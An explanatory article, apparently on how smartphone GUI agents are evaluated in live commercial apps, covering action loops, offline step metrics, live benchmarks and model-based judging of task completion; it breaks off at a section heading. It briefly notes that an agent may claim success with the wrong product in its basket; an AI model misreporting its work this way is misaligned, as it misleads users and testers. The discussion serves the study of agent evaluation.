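# How smartphone agents are evaluated on live commercial apps

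## What is being tested when a phone agent uses a live commercial app?

A smartphone GUI agent is an AI system that operates a phone through its graphical user interface (GUI), the same screens, buttons and text boxes a person uses. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent taps, types and swipes until it has carried the instruction out. Because the agent works from what an app displays, it can operate apps that offer no connection for outside software. Researchers and companies compare agents by giving them a list of tasks and reporting a success rate, the share of attempted tasks that count as complete under a stated rule. Completed tasks are fairly easy to count in apps the testers control, but much harder to count in the shopping, email, travel and storage apps people have on their phones, because the owners of those apps give testers no access to the data behind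 the screen.

Consumers already use such agents. In March 2026, Google's Gemini assistant began operating six apps from other companies, including Uber, DoorDash and Starbucks, on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and later on Google's Pixel 10. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found 114 permitted apps on the stable version of Android 17 by 12 November, plus 20 test entries on an experimental version. Some listed apps, such as Microsoft Word and Outlook, did not yet work, and Gemini cannot operate unlisted apps. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, asked Gemini to compare rides to the airport in Uber, add groceries to a basket in the Indian delivery app Blinkit and repeat an old coffee order in the food delivery app Zomato. It managed all three, the last two after some back-and-forth, and left the payment to the user.

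App owners in China have been less welcoming. According to The Straits Times' *Pocket-size AI* (2026), a prototype phone built around ByteDance's Doubao assistant sold out in December 2025, and within days Alibaba, Tencent and JD.com restricted the assistant's access to their platforms. Two phones unveiled in July 2026, Nubia's NaviX Ultra and StepFun's STEPX Neo, rely more on cooperation with app owners. In Japan, the US start-up Brain Technologies has sold an agent phone with SoftBank since April, but the phone often failed to carry out requests at a demonstration that month. According to Grush's *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Duet and Meta's Muse also run errands for their users, but they run on their own virtual machines. They are therefore not phone agents in the sense meant here.

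### The loop

*Computer use*, Google's developer documentation for this ability in its Gemini models, describes the cycle in which an agent works. A program sends the model the user's instruction and a screenshot. The model returns an action, such as a tap at a certain point, and a short explanation of its purpose. The program performs the action and sends back a new screenshot. Each cycle is called a step, and the ordered record of all screens and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory.

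The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, puts the same cycle into a formula:

(rₜ, aₜ) = π(I, oₜ, hₜ)

Here I is the instruction, oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, and hₜ is the history of earlier observations, reasoning and actions. The model π uses these to produce reasoning, rₜ, and an action, aₜ. In an ordinary phone task, oₜ is just the current screenshot, so a price the agent scrolled past three steps ago is only in hₜ, and the agent has to keep track of it. Alibaba's system can also issue several actions in one decision without looking at the screen in between, which makes its step counts hard to compare with those of agents that look at the screen before every action.

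Phone agents usually choose from a small set of actions. The commands in the table below come from a working script in *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* (Schmid, 2026), except for the last two rows, which come from Alibaba's agent.

| Action | What it does | Command sent to the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Tap | Touches one point | `input tap` with two coordinates |
| Long press | Holds a point, for two seconds by default | `input swipe` from the point to itself |
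| Swipe or drag | Moves between two points; also scrolls | `input swipe` with start and end points |
| Type | Enters text in the selected field | `input text` |
| Back, home, enter | Presses a system key | `input keyevent` with the key's number |
| Open app | Starts a named app | `monkey` with the app's package name |
| Wait | Lets a page load | None |
| Ask the user | Requests missing information or a confirmation | None |
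| Finish | Ends the attempt with an answer and a status, success or failed | None |

Not every agent has an explicit action for finishing. Schmid's script stops when the model replies in words without requesting another action, or after 100 turns. With or without such an action, a trajectory normally ends with the agent's claim that the task is done. A tester cannot take that claim as evidence, because an agent can report success with the wrong product in the basket.

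### Between the model and the phone

Test rigs commonly connect to the phone through Android Debug Bridge (ADB), Google's command-line tool for app developers. Google's *Android Debug Bridge (adb)* describes the tool as a client and a server on the tester's computer, plus a background process on the phone that runs the commands it receives. ADB connects over USB or Wi-Fi once someone has turned on debugging in the phone's developer settings and approved the computer.

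Schmid's script converts Gemini's output into a touch with simple arithmetic. Gemini gives positions on a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the phone. For a tap at x = 500, y = 300 on a screen 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high, the script divides each number by 1,000 and multiplies x by the width and y by the height, which gives 540 and 720. It then runs `adb shell input tap 540 720`.

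Many rigs also collect the accessibility tree, a structured record of the screen that Android maintains for screen readers, the programs that read interfaces aloud to blind users. For each element, the tree gives its type, its exact rectangle, whether it responds to a tap, and a short description if the developer wrote one. For a basket icon, the tree can supply the name "Basket" and the exact edges, while a screenshot supplies only pixels. But developers often leave out the description. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, examined AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded phone tasks, and found descriptions on 57.27% of the elements that needed one under their rule. For text fields, checkboxes and other input controls, the figure was 27.21%. These are lower bounds because the count includes decorative pictures, which the tree does not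 distinguish from meaningful ones. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents*, report that such text records are long, full of irrelevant detail and sometimes unavailable, which is why many agents now work from the screenshot.

So a test measures a model together with the program around it, and that program can greatly affect the result. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) kept the underlying model fixed and changed only the surrounding parts, such as how the agent receives the screen and how it records past actions. Performance ranged from 4.72% to 42.72%. Consumer products also differ from test rigs in how they control the phone. Gemini uses a framework described in Google's *Android Computer Control*, in which a preinstalled assistant asks the user's permission, opens the app on a hidden virtual display, captures the screen and simulates touches there,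 and can hand control back to the user. A score from an ADB rig therefore provides evidence about the model inside such a product but doesn't measure the product as a whole.

### A mouse, four stars or more

We use one example task throughout: *In a shopping app, find the cheapest wireless mouse rated four stars or more that the shop can deliver to a given address, add one to the basket and stop before payment.* If the address is already saved in the account, a plausible trajectory has ten steps.

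| Step | What the screen shows | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The phone's home screen | Open the shopping app |
| 2 | The app's front page, with offers and a search box | Tap the search box |
| 3 | An empty search page | Type "wireless mouse" and press enter |
| 4 | Results in the shop's own order, with filter buttons above them | Tap "4 stars and up" |
| 5 | A shorter list | Tap "Sort" |
| 6 | A menu of sorting options | Tap "Price: low to high" |
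| 7 | An advertisement, a mouse mat, then a wireless mouse | Tap the wireless mouse |
| 8 | The product page: 4.3 stars, delivery to the given address on Thursday | Tap "Add to basket" |
| 9 | The same page, with a note that the basket holds one item | Tap the basket icon |
| 10 | The basket: one mouse, and a checkout button | Declare the task complete |

Most of these steps are routine. A hasty agent goes wrong at step 7, because the first item in the sorted list is an advertisement and the second is not a mouse. At step 8 the agent must check the rating and the address before tapping. Step 9 doesn't change the basket, and an agent that skipped it would still have done what the user asked, but it produces a screenshot that a judge can use later. At step 10 the agent must avoid tapping the most prominent button on the screen. The instruction is also ambiguous, because "cheapest" could mean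 the lowest price with or without delivery.

Tasks in other kinds of app have the same structure. In an email app, the agent might have to find the latest message from the landlord and forward its attachment to a named colleague. In a travel app, it might have to find the cheapest direct train between two cities that leaves before nine next Tuesday, and stop before payment. In a file storage app, it might have to create a folder for this year's receipts, move the three newest PDF files into it and give one contact permission to view the folder.

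### Why the commercial app is the hard case

After step 8, the basket is a record on the shopping company's servers, and the phone only displays it. A tester who owned the app could run a program to look up the record and confirm that it contained one item, the right one. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers of commercial apps can't access the databases, the complete interface trees or the server responses. That leaves screenshots and perhaps a partial accessibility tree. The tester also may not know which mouse is cheapest, because that depends on the shop's stock and prices at that moment. Somebody has to look it up close to the time of the run.

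A second difficulty is that the agent can fill the same basket in many ways. It could sort before filtering, browse the electronics category without searching, or add the mouse straight from the list of results. Im and colleagues had annotators mark every acceptable action on 4,173 screens from 508 tasks and counted 2.95 per screen on average. A test that accepts only one recorded route will therefore score some acceptable actions as errors.

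The app also changes with the account and the day. If the account's default address is somewhere else, the agent needs a few extra steps to change it, and the mouse that was cheapest on Monday may have sold out by Tuesday. Im and colleagues list advertisements, pop-ups, stored user data and app updates as causes of changes in behaviour between runs. The Alibaba team adds permission requests, network failures and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites and apps use to keep automated visitors out. In Siddiqui's trial of Gemini, the agent was asked to order a dish through Zomato. It first had to get past an unrelated screen about dark mode, and it finished with the right dish and a free dessert in the basket. A user would be pleased with that result, but a rule that required exactly one item in the basket would count it as a failure.

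### Four kinds of evaluation

Testers respond to these difficulties in four ways, each with a drawback. In offline evaluation, the agent receives stored screenshots instead of using a running app, and a program compares the action it predicts for each one with a recorded correct action. The stored screen for step 5 of the mouse task appears whatever the agent chose at step 4, so the test is inexpensive and repeatable, but the agent's mistakes never affect the screens it sees next. In live evaluation, the agent acts in the real commercial app, with a real account, content and network.

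A sandbox is a test environment where the tester can restore the starting state and a program can read the final state. One example is AndroidWorld, a widely used set of 116 tasks. A simulated copy is an app that testers build to imitate a commercial one and fill with data they control. The apps in *APPSim-Bench* (2026), for instance, have no link to commercial services, user accounts or payment systems, and their data are synthetic or written by hand. Research papers often use "online" for both sandboxes and live apps, as Im and colleagues do, which can hide the difference between the two, the one that matters most here.

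The Alibaba team uses both sandboxes and live apps. Its infrastructure can run up to 10,000 sandboxes at once, though the phone version offers only 20 apps. Its live setup covers more than 150 apps but needs over 100 physical phones, a scheduler that takes faulty phones out of service, and people to inspect them before they go back into use.

### From 33 instructions to several hundred

Live evaluation began on a small scale. *Mobile-Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, January 2024) introduced an agent and a test set for it, Mobile-Eval. The agent used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could identify a sensible target to tap but could not reliably locate it, so separate text and icon detection tools supplied the coordinates. The agent's eight operations included "Stop". The test set covered ten common apps, including Alibaba.com, Gmail, Google Maps, TikTok and YouTube. Each app had three instructions: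 a simple one, one with extra requirements, and a vague one that left the agent to work out what to do or which app to use. Three more instructions each required two apps, bringing the total to 33.

By 2026, the sets of tasks on live apps had grown at least tenfold. AndroidDaily has 350 tasks in 94 commercial apps, and Alibaba's MobileWorld-Real has more than 400 tasks in over 100 apps.

Wang and colleagues reported that the agent completed 28 of the 33 instructions. They also measured the share of its steps that were correct and compared its number of steps with a person's. A higher share of correct steps did not always mean success. On the vague Chrome instruction, to find out the result of a basketball game, the agent completed the task even though only 43% of its steps were correct and it took eight steps where a person took five. On the second Gmail instruction, 56% of its steps were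 correct, but it failed the email task.

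## How are step-by-step action records scored, and do step scores predict task completion?

In offline evaluation, a person first does the task on a phone while a tool records each screen and action as the reference trajectory. The agent then works through the recorded screens, and the history it receives contains the person's actions instead of its own.

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the sizes of the main collections in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*. Android in the Wild (AITW), from 2023, has 715,142 recorded demonstrations, averaging 6.5 steps each. AndroidControl has 15,283, averaging 5.5 steps. Their own collection, HyperTrack, has 16,080 tasks from 674 Chinese apps.

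AndroidControl includes high-level instructions, which state the user's goal, and low-level ones, which describe the next action, such as "tap the search box". UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a ByteDance model trained to operate interfaces, matched the recorded action on 93.04% of steps with low-level instructions and on 69.09% with high-level ones. Only the high-level score gives much evidence of whether an agent can plan a task.

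### Four metrics, and how near a tap must fall

Suppose a reference trajectory has n steps. For step i, let Tᵢ be 1 if the predicted action has the same type as the recorded one (a tap for a tap, a swipe for a swipe) and 0 if not. Let Eᵢ be 1 if the details match as well. Let k be the number of steps before the first mismatch. Then:

Type match = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) / n

Exact match = (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ) / n

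Progress = k / n

Whole-episode success = E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₙ

Whole-episode success is 1 only if every action matches. Benchmarks usually calculate the two step metrics over the pooled steps of all tasks, but average progress and whole-episode success over tasks. Exact match is also called "step accuracy" or "action matching score". Some benchmarks define progress by intermediate goals instead of consecutive steps.

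The matching rule depends on the action. Qu and colleagues require typed text to be identical to the recorded text and a swipe to go in the same direction. *AndroidLens* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is more lenient about text, using a similarity score based on how many characters would have to change. If the recorded text is "wireless mouse" and the agent types "cordless mouse", three of the 14 characters differ, giving a similarity of 0.79. The same answer scores zero under the identical-text rule, though most shops would return much the same products for both phrases.

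A predicted tap usually counts as correct if it falls inside a rectangle around the target, so the score depends on how the rectangle was drawn. *SecAgent* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows an example from another dataset, GUIOdyssey, where automatic segmentation produced a rectangle of the wrong size. For SecAgent's own dataset, people drew the rectangles.

Distance from the target is an alternative. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Step-GUI Technical Report*, use a graded version as a reward in training:

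r = exp(−(dₓ⁴ + dᵧ⁴))

Here dₓ and dᵧ are the horizontal and vertical misses, each divided by a tolerance. A tap that misses in only one direction earns 0.94 at half the tolerance, 0.37 at the full tolerance, and almost nothing at one and a half times the tolerance. But any fixed distance causes problems on crowded screens. To group taps that expressed the same decision, Qu and colleagues used a radius of 70 units on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, which is about 76 pixels across and 168 down on a 1,080 by 2,400 screen. On a dense page, this merged taps on several different small buttons.

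### Scoring the mouse task

Suppose the ten-step mouse task is the reference trajectory, and one agent sorts the results by price before filtering them by rating. At step 4, where the person tapped "4 stars and up", it taps "Sort". The test then shows it the stored screen for step 5, where the filter is already active, and from there its actions match the person's to the end. A second agent matches the person's actions at every step except step 7, where it taps the advertisement.

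| | Taps "Sort" at step 4 | Taps the advertisement at step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Type match | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Exact match | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| Progress | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Whole-episode success | 0 | 0 |
| Likely result in the live app | The right mouse in the basket | The wrong product, unless the agent notices |

Sorting first is a valid way to do the task, but the agent that did so scores no higher on any metric in the table than the agent misled by the advertisement. Its progress score is lower, because its harmless deviation came earlier.

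### Accepting more than one route

The simplest fix is to accept several actions on the same screen. Yan and colleagues at StepFun built AndroidDaily's static set alongside an early version of the live benchmark. It has 3,146 actions and allows a tap to have more than one valid target. Xie and colleagues did the same for CMGUI-Bench, a test of 390 tasks and 2,574 steps in 44 Chinese apps. Their annotators reviewed every step and added alternatives, such as choosing a suggested search instead of pressing the search button, or swiping sideways to a page instead of tapping its tab. Under this rule, tapping "Sort" at step 4 is correct if the annotators listed it.

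AndroidLens accepts alternative sequences of steps within a trajectory. Its 571 tasks average 26.1 steps, and a prediction counts if it matches any of the recorded routes. To limit the work, Cao and colleagues recorded only alternatives that were equal in length and at most three steps long. In the mouse task, filtering and then sorting takes three taps, as does sorting and then filtering, so this rule can cover both orders. It can't cover browsing the electronics category, because that route has a different length.

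A more ambitious fix joins many recorded trajectories into a graph. Each node is a screen and each link is an action that leads to another screen, so the agent's choice determines what it sees next. *MobiFlow* (2026), from a team led by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, shows why this is feasible. In 30 popular apps, a screen had 55.8 interactive elements on average, but only 1.7 were relevant to a given task. Over three steps, that gives about 174,000 possible paths, of which only about five are relevant. For a task of roughly 15 steps, posting a comment on the social network Weibo, seven recordings covered every valid route. The team could collect them and build the graph in under ten minutes.

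Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SMAN-Bench*, tested the same agents against a single recorded path and on a graph with many paths. GPT-4o inside an agent program called Mobile-Agent-v2 completed 13.5% of the simpler tasks with the single path and 25.5% with the graph, but Qwen-VL-Max inside another program, AppAgent, fell from 20.5% to 12.6%. The graph accepts more routes, but it doesn't give agents the corrected history, so an agent that makes a wrong turn has to find its own way back. The graph is also incomplete, and searches outside a prepared list count as invalid even when they are sensible.

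Subsequence matching allows extra steps. The tester lists the required actions, g₁ to gₘ, and accepts any trajectory that contains them in that order, even with other actions in between. An agent is not penalized for closing a pop-up or scrolling down for another look. The method needs a graph or a running app, because stored screenshots alone don't include the screens that the extra steps would lead to.

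The rule still rejects an agent that sorts first if the list puts the filter before the sort. AndroidLens addresses this in its live test by applying a similar idea to intermediate goals, or milestones. Some milestones must occur in a set order, while others, such as filtering by price and by brand, may occur in either order. Allowing extra steps can also let a wrong result pass, because an agent that adds the right mouse and then a second one has performed every required action in order.

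### When the agent lacks the recorded action

The recorded action for step 1 of the mouse task is an "open app" command. An agent without this command opens the same app by tapping its icon on the home screen, but fails even the type match.

To avoid such penalties, Qu and colleagues count a step only if the predicted action exists in both the benchmark's action set and the model's. They report results only for tasks where at least 95% of steps meet this condition. On AndroidControl and HyperTrack, they also leave out steps where the recorded action is to open an app.

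This is fairer than marking every unsupported action wrong, but the agent's predictions determine which steps count. Two agents may therefore be scored on slightly different steps, and an unsupported action that was a mistake is left out of the score. The 95% condition keeps the effect on scores small. If an agent scored 90% on the steps that counted, and every excluded step was an error, its true score would be 85.5%.

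Such choices can change a published score considerably. Xie and colleagues report 46.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B on AndroidControl, while Qu and colleagues report 57.13% or 59.95%, depending on the version of the model. The two teams may also have used different prompts and test samples, so the treatment of app-opening steps may not explain the whole gap.

An agent and a benchmark may define the same action differently. "Swipe up" can describe the movement of the finger or the movement of the page, and these are opposites. On CMGUI-Bench, seven of the 13 models that Xie and colleagues compared scored below 6% on swipes, though most of them were accurate on taps. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, scored 89.0% on taps and 4.4% on swipes. An agent that swiped in one of the four directions at random would be right about a quarter of the time, so these models must either have used some other action where the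 annotators swiped or have described the direction the other way round.

Errors on the finishing action can lower whole-episode scores even more. UI-TARS-7B correctly declared a task complete at only 8.3% of the points where it should have, and GUI-R1-7B at only 8.7%. Since a complete trajectory ends with that declaration, they could get at most about 8.3% and 8.7% of episodes entirely right. Their actual scores were 2.5% and 7.9%. In a live app, an agent that fills the basket correctly but fails to stop may or may not then do something harmful, and some testers would count its attempt as a success.

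An agent can also overfit to one benchmark. AgentCPM-GUI-8B matched 91.32% of actions on CAGUI, a Chinese test set that its developers built, and 54.26% on HyperTrack. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 67.38% and 74.96% on the same two sets. Both sets consist of recorded tasks in Chinese apps, but the two agents rank in opposite order on them.

### The Step-GUI comparison

Yan and colleagues published the clearest comparison of static and live scores in December 2025, when they introduced Step-GUI, StepFun's family of phone and computer agents. They tested six models on AndroidDaily's 3,146 static actions and three of those models on 235 live tasks in real apps, where a language model judged whether each task was complete. The smaller Step-GUI-4B, which is not in the table, scored 87.02% on the static actions and 49.06% on the live tasks.

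| Share correct (%) | Step-GUI-8B | UI-TARS-1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap | 88.37 | 84.43 | 51.97 | 12.65 | 5.56 |
| Type text | 88.25 | 73.49 | 63.25 | 52.41 | 17.77 |
| Swipe | 71.43 | 48.05 | 46.75 | 31.17 | 50.65 |
| Open app ("AWAKE") | 99.43 | 25.48 | 0.00 | 10.84 | 1.33 |
| "INFO" | 86.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Finish | 94.41 | 70.19 | 68.99 | 44.85 | 53.48 |
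| Wait | 95.29 | 24.71 | 21.18 | 5.88 | 21.18 |
| Long press | 66.67 | 66.67 | 33.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **All static actions** | 89.91 | 67.69 | 43.74 | 17.73 | 10.90 |
| **Live tasks completed** | 52.50 | 56.64 | – | – | – |

Step-GUI-8B led UI-TARS-1.5 by 22 points on the static set but trailed it by 4 on the live tasks, a difference of about ten tasks out of 235. The standard error of a difference between two such live scores is about 4.6 points if the runs are treated as independent, so the reversal could be due to chance. A training chart in the same report also shows Step-GUI-8B reaching 65.06% on the live tasks, which would put it ahead of UI-TARS-1.5. At least for the scores in the main table, a very large static lead brought no visible advantage in live use.

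The breakdown by action suggests why. The two models were only four points apart on taps. The widest gaps were in opening apps, waiting and INFO, a text action that UI-TARS-1.5 never got right. The percentages for opening apps fit a total of 526 such actions, of which Step-GUI-8B would have matched 523 and UI-TARS-1.5 134. If that total is right, opening apps accounts for about 12 of the 22 points. In live use, an agent can open an app by tapping its icon instead. Yan and colleagues had trained Step-GUI with their own set of actions, so a test written in those actions suited it.

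The live results also varied by type of task. On tasks with conditions or repeated actions, UI-TARS-1.5 completed 60.38% and Step-GUI-8B 42.86%. On tasks with the most ambiguous instructions, Step-GUI-8B completed 61.54% and UI-TARS-1.5 57.89%. Each completed only about 14% of composite tasks, which combine several operations.

### Why did the general models score so low?

A lack of knowledge about Chinese apps is probably not the main cause of the low AndroidDaily scores of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, although Yan and colleagues give that explanation. Claude scored 10.90% on AndroidDaily, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed about as well as UI-TARS-1.5-7B in Xu and colleagues' single-path test, which draws on 49 widely used apps including QQ Music and Baidu Maps. Claude matched 76.2% of actions on simpler tasks and 77.1% on longer ones, while UI-TARS matched 72.2% and 77.5%.

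Action format probably explains part of the difference. Four unrelated models scored exactly zero on INFO, more likely because the command was unfamiliar than because they didn't know the apps. But format can't explain all of the difference, because Claude hit the right target on only 5.56% of taps. Even if it had opened every app correctly, its static score would have been only about 27%.

A model can get a tap's coordinates wrong in two ways. It may be unable to locate the button precisely, a weakness the Mobile-Agent team had already found in GPT-4V. Or it may locate the button but give its position on a different scale from the one the scoring program expects, as would happen if the program read Gemini's 0-to-999 coordinates as pixels.

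*MobiFlow* removed much of this difficulty by giving its general models screens on which a separate tool had already marked the elements they could use. GPT-5 completed 49.7% of the basic tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 43.6%, compared with 60.4% for UI-TARS-1.5. These models are newer than some in the StepFun test, and the tasks differ, so the figures don't isolate the effect of marking the elements. Running AndroidDaily's static set once with coordinates and once with numbered elements would separate knowledge of the apps from the ability to point to the right place on the screen.

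### Does 90% per step mean 35% per task?

A common way to estimate task success from step accuracy is to assume that errors are independent and that any single error ruins the task. An agent that gets each step right with probability p then completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.9, it would complete about 35% of ten-step tasks and about 6% of tasks with 26 steps, the average length in AndroidLens. To complete 90% of ten-step tasks, it would need to get almost 99% of steps right.

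Offline whole-episode scores are good for checking the independence assumption, because one mismatch fails the whole episode by definition. The table compares pⁿ with reported results, using each test's average number of steps as n.

| Test and agent | Average steps | Exact match (%) | pⁿ (%) | Reported whole-episode success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMGUI-Bench, SecAgent-3B | 6.6 | 96.4 | 79 | 80.0 |
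| CMGUI-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.6 | 91.1 | 54 | 59.7 |
| CMGUI-Bench, AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 6.6 | 84.9 | 34 | 39.0 |
| CMGUI-Bench, UI-TARS-7B | 6.6 | 63.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| SMAN-Bench simple, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 5.62 | 72.2 | 16 | 39.0 |
| SMAN-Bench complex, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 8.21 | 77.5 | 12 | 38.5 |

On CMGUI-Bench, the formula's predictions are close to the actual completion rates, though the better agents complete slightly more tasks than predicted. This doesn't necessarily mean that errors depend on one another, because a mix of short and long tasks produces more successes than the formula predicts from the average length. The formula also reflects how much a modest gain in step accuracy can raise task completion. When Xie and colleagues gave their agent one earlier screenshot and action, its step accuracy rose from 85.3% to 94.8%, and its whole-episode success doubled from 36.2% to 72.8%.

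On SMAN-Bench, the agent completed two to three times as many tasks as the formula predicts. Its errors must have been concentrated in some tasks, leaving others error-free. Suppose half of all ten-step tasks are easy, with 99% accuracy per step, and half are hard, with 81%. The average is 90% per step, but the agent completes 51% of tasks, compared with 35% if every step had 90% accuracy. Errors will concentrate this way when an agent performs well in one app and badly in another, or when a screen requires the same difficult skill several times.

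Errors in a live app often don't make the task fail either. An agent that taps the advertisement can press "back". If it noticed and repaired half of its errors, a 10% error rate per step would effectively become 5%, and it would complete 60% of ten-step tasks. In Cao and colleagues' live test, UI-TARS-1.5-7B took 1.29 times as many steps as a person to reach the same milestones, which is a sign of such repairs. In an extreme case from the early Mobile-Agent test, the basketball search succeeded with only 43% of its steps correct.

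In live runs, one error can also lead to others, which offline tests prevent by restoring the correct history at every step. Cao and colleagues describe agents that reached an unexpected page and got stuck in endless loops. A step score can therefore underestimate an agent that recovers well and overestimate one that gets lost easily.

The Step-GUI figures show how far off the calculation can be. Over six steps, the static scores give an expected completion rate of 53% for Step-GUI-8B, almost exactly its live result, but only 10% for UI-TARS-1.5, which completed 57% of the live tasks.

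### The same agents offline and on real phones

In a broader comparison for AndroidLens, Cao and colleagues scored eight agents offline, then ran them on real phones for 110 of the 571 tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. GPT-4o judged which milestones each agent reached, and a task counted as complete if the agent reached them all. The offline column gives exact-match scores when agents were given high-level instructions.

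| Agent | Offline exact match (%) | Live tasks completed (%) | Live milestones reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 54.21 | 10.00 | 46.31 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 51.24 | 5.45 | 40.06 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 50.03 | 12.73 | 50.47 |
| UI-Venus-Navi-7B | 45.65 | 6.36 | 39.08 |
| GPT-4o + UGround | 45.61 | 7.27 | 39.65 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 43.25 | 1.82 | 40.39 |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 32.92 | 6.36 | 40.83 |
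| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.88 | 0.00 | 29.89 |

The rankings by offline match and live completion are loosely similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.61 (1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation). The worst agent offline was also the worst live, and two of the top three offline were the top two live. The offline score was little help in predicting how the other agents ranked live. UI-TARS-7B-DPO was second offline and sixth live, while Mobile-Agent-v2 was seventh offline and joint fourth live. Some of this is noise, since the live scores of those two agents differ by a single task.

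Average progress was much higher in the live test than offline. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, it was 46.31% live and 23.28% offline. Cao and colleagues attribute this to agents being able to retry and correct mistakes. That is plausible, but the live test also used fewer tasks and recognised progress more leniently, so retries may explain only part of the difference.

Qu and colleagues compared six models' offline scores with their success in the AndroidWorld sandbox, where an agent's mistakes affect what it sees next. The rank correlation was 0.66, which could easily be due to chance with only six models. One of the large exceptions was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which matched slightly more recorded actions than Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking (56.68% against 54.52%) but completed far fewer AndroidWorld tasks (13.0% against 52.0%).

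The same team tried to bring offline tests closer to real use by changing the history the agent receives. In their semi-online evaluation, the agent keeps its own reasoning from each earlier step where its action matched the reference, and receives the recorded history only for steps where it didn't. The rank correlation with AndroidWorld rose to 0.77, but the entire rise comes from those two Qwen models swapping ranks, so it is weak evidence that the test is better. The main limitation also remains, because the next screen is still the stored one. Qu and colleagues present the method as an approximation, not a substitute for running the agent.

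### What stored screens are good for

Offline scoring is most useful for diagnosing why an agent fails. Comparing type match with exact match separates errors in choosing an action from errors in locating its target. On AndroidLens, UI-TARS-1.5-7B chose to tap in 94.45% of the steps that required it but tapped the right target in only 62.34%, so it needed to locate targets more accurately, particularly small buttons. Comparing scores on step-by-step instructions with scores on goal-only instructions separates execution from planning. Aguvis-7B scored 64.25% when the test described each next action and 12.15% when it gave only the goal. The screens and recorded actions were the same, which suggests the agent had trouble keeping track of the task.

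Stored screens also let testers change one thing while keeping everything else the same, which they cannot do in a live app. Xu and colleagues inserted one advertisement into each of the 2,504 trajectories in AITZ, a cleaned-up set of AITW trajectories. OS-Atlas-7B's step accuracy fell only from 48.6% to 45.1%, but the agent responded correctly to the advertisement itself just 21.7% of the time. In a live app, most of its wrong responses to the advertisement would have taken it off course.

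Recorded steps also make it practical to repeat tests many times. To measure how consistently models chose the right action, Qu and colleagues sampled 512 answers for each of 3,438 steps, about 1.76 million predictions per model in each setting. They also trained a model on sets of recordings that ranged from 16 tasks to more than 13,000, and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Testing every version live would have required many phones and accounts, and the apps would have changed during the work. Recorded tests can also include payment steps, because predicting a tap on "Pay now" doesn't make a purchase.

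## How is task completion judged when the app hides its data?

In a live test, the tester has no stored answers to compare with and can't read the shop's record of the basket, so they have to infer the result from the trajectory or find some other trace of it after the run. The methods differ mainly in how much of the trajectory they use as evidence and how much a person has to write about each task beforehand.

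### Words on the screen

*SPA-BENCH* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) starts by checking text. For each single-app task, a person did the task on a phone and noted the words that a correct final screen must contain. One task, which resembles the mouse task, is to search the Chinese shopping app JD.com for Sony's WH-1000XM4 headphones, filter the results to those under 2,000 yuan, open a product page, add the product to the basket and look at the basket. The required text is "Sony", "WH" and "checkout", with the first and last in Chinese.

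A text-recognition program looks for these words in the last screenshot. If any are missing, it works backward through the earlier screenshots until it finds one that contains them all. If none does, the attempt fails. If one does, GPT-4o receives the instruction, the screenshots and the actions, and judges whether the agent completed the task. The text check costs little to run, and because of it, 31% of the English attempts and 67% of the Chinese ones didn't need to go to GPT-4o.

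For the mouse task, the required text might be "wireless mouse" and "checkout". The tester can't include the product's name because it depends on the shop's stock and prices. An attempt that ended with an expensive wireless mouse in the basket would pass the text check, as would a JD.com attempt that skipped the price filter. An agent that added the right mouse but never opened the basket could fail, because "checkout" might not have appeared on any screen. The text check helps discard attempts that never came near the goal, but GPT-4o has to judge the difficult cases.

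GPT-4o's instructions allow the agent to do independent parts of a task in any order, correct its own mistakes and take harmless extra steps. Details must match exactly, so an iPhone 12 does not count as an iPhone 11. Filtering counts only if the agent uses the app's own filter, so typing "wireless mouse 4 stars" into the search box would fail. That rule is reasonable when the task specifies the filter, as the JD.com task does. But the mouse task states only a goal, and an agent could satisfy the user without filtering by opening the cheapest mouse's page, seeing 4.3 stars and adding it.

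SPA-Bench also has 40 tasks that involve two or three apps. These tasks can end in many ways, so Chen and colleagues drop the text check. A model divides the instruction into subtasks, each tied to one app, and a person reviews the division. Another model splits the trajectory into segments, one for each app in the expected order. The judge then evaluates the segments in order and stops at the first failure. If a later subtask depends on an earlier result, the judge also receives a summary of that result.

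One task that spans two apps is to compare the prices of the board game Catan on Amazon and Temu and add the cheaper copy to the basket. To judge the Temu part of the run, the judging model needs the Amazon price, which it gets from the summary. If the expected order is Amazon and then Temu, but Amazon is cheaper, the agent has to return to Amazon to add the game to the basket, and the judging model may look for that step in the wrong part of the run.

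### Required screens and required taps

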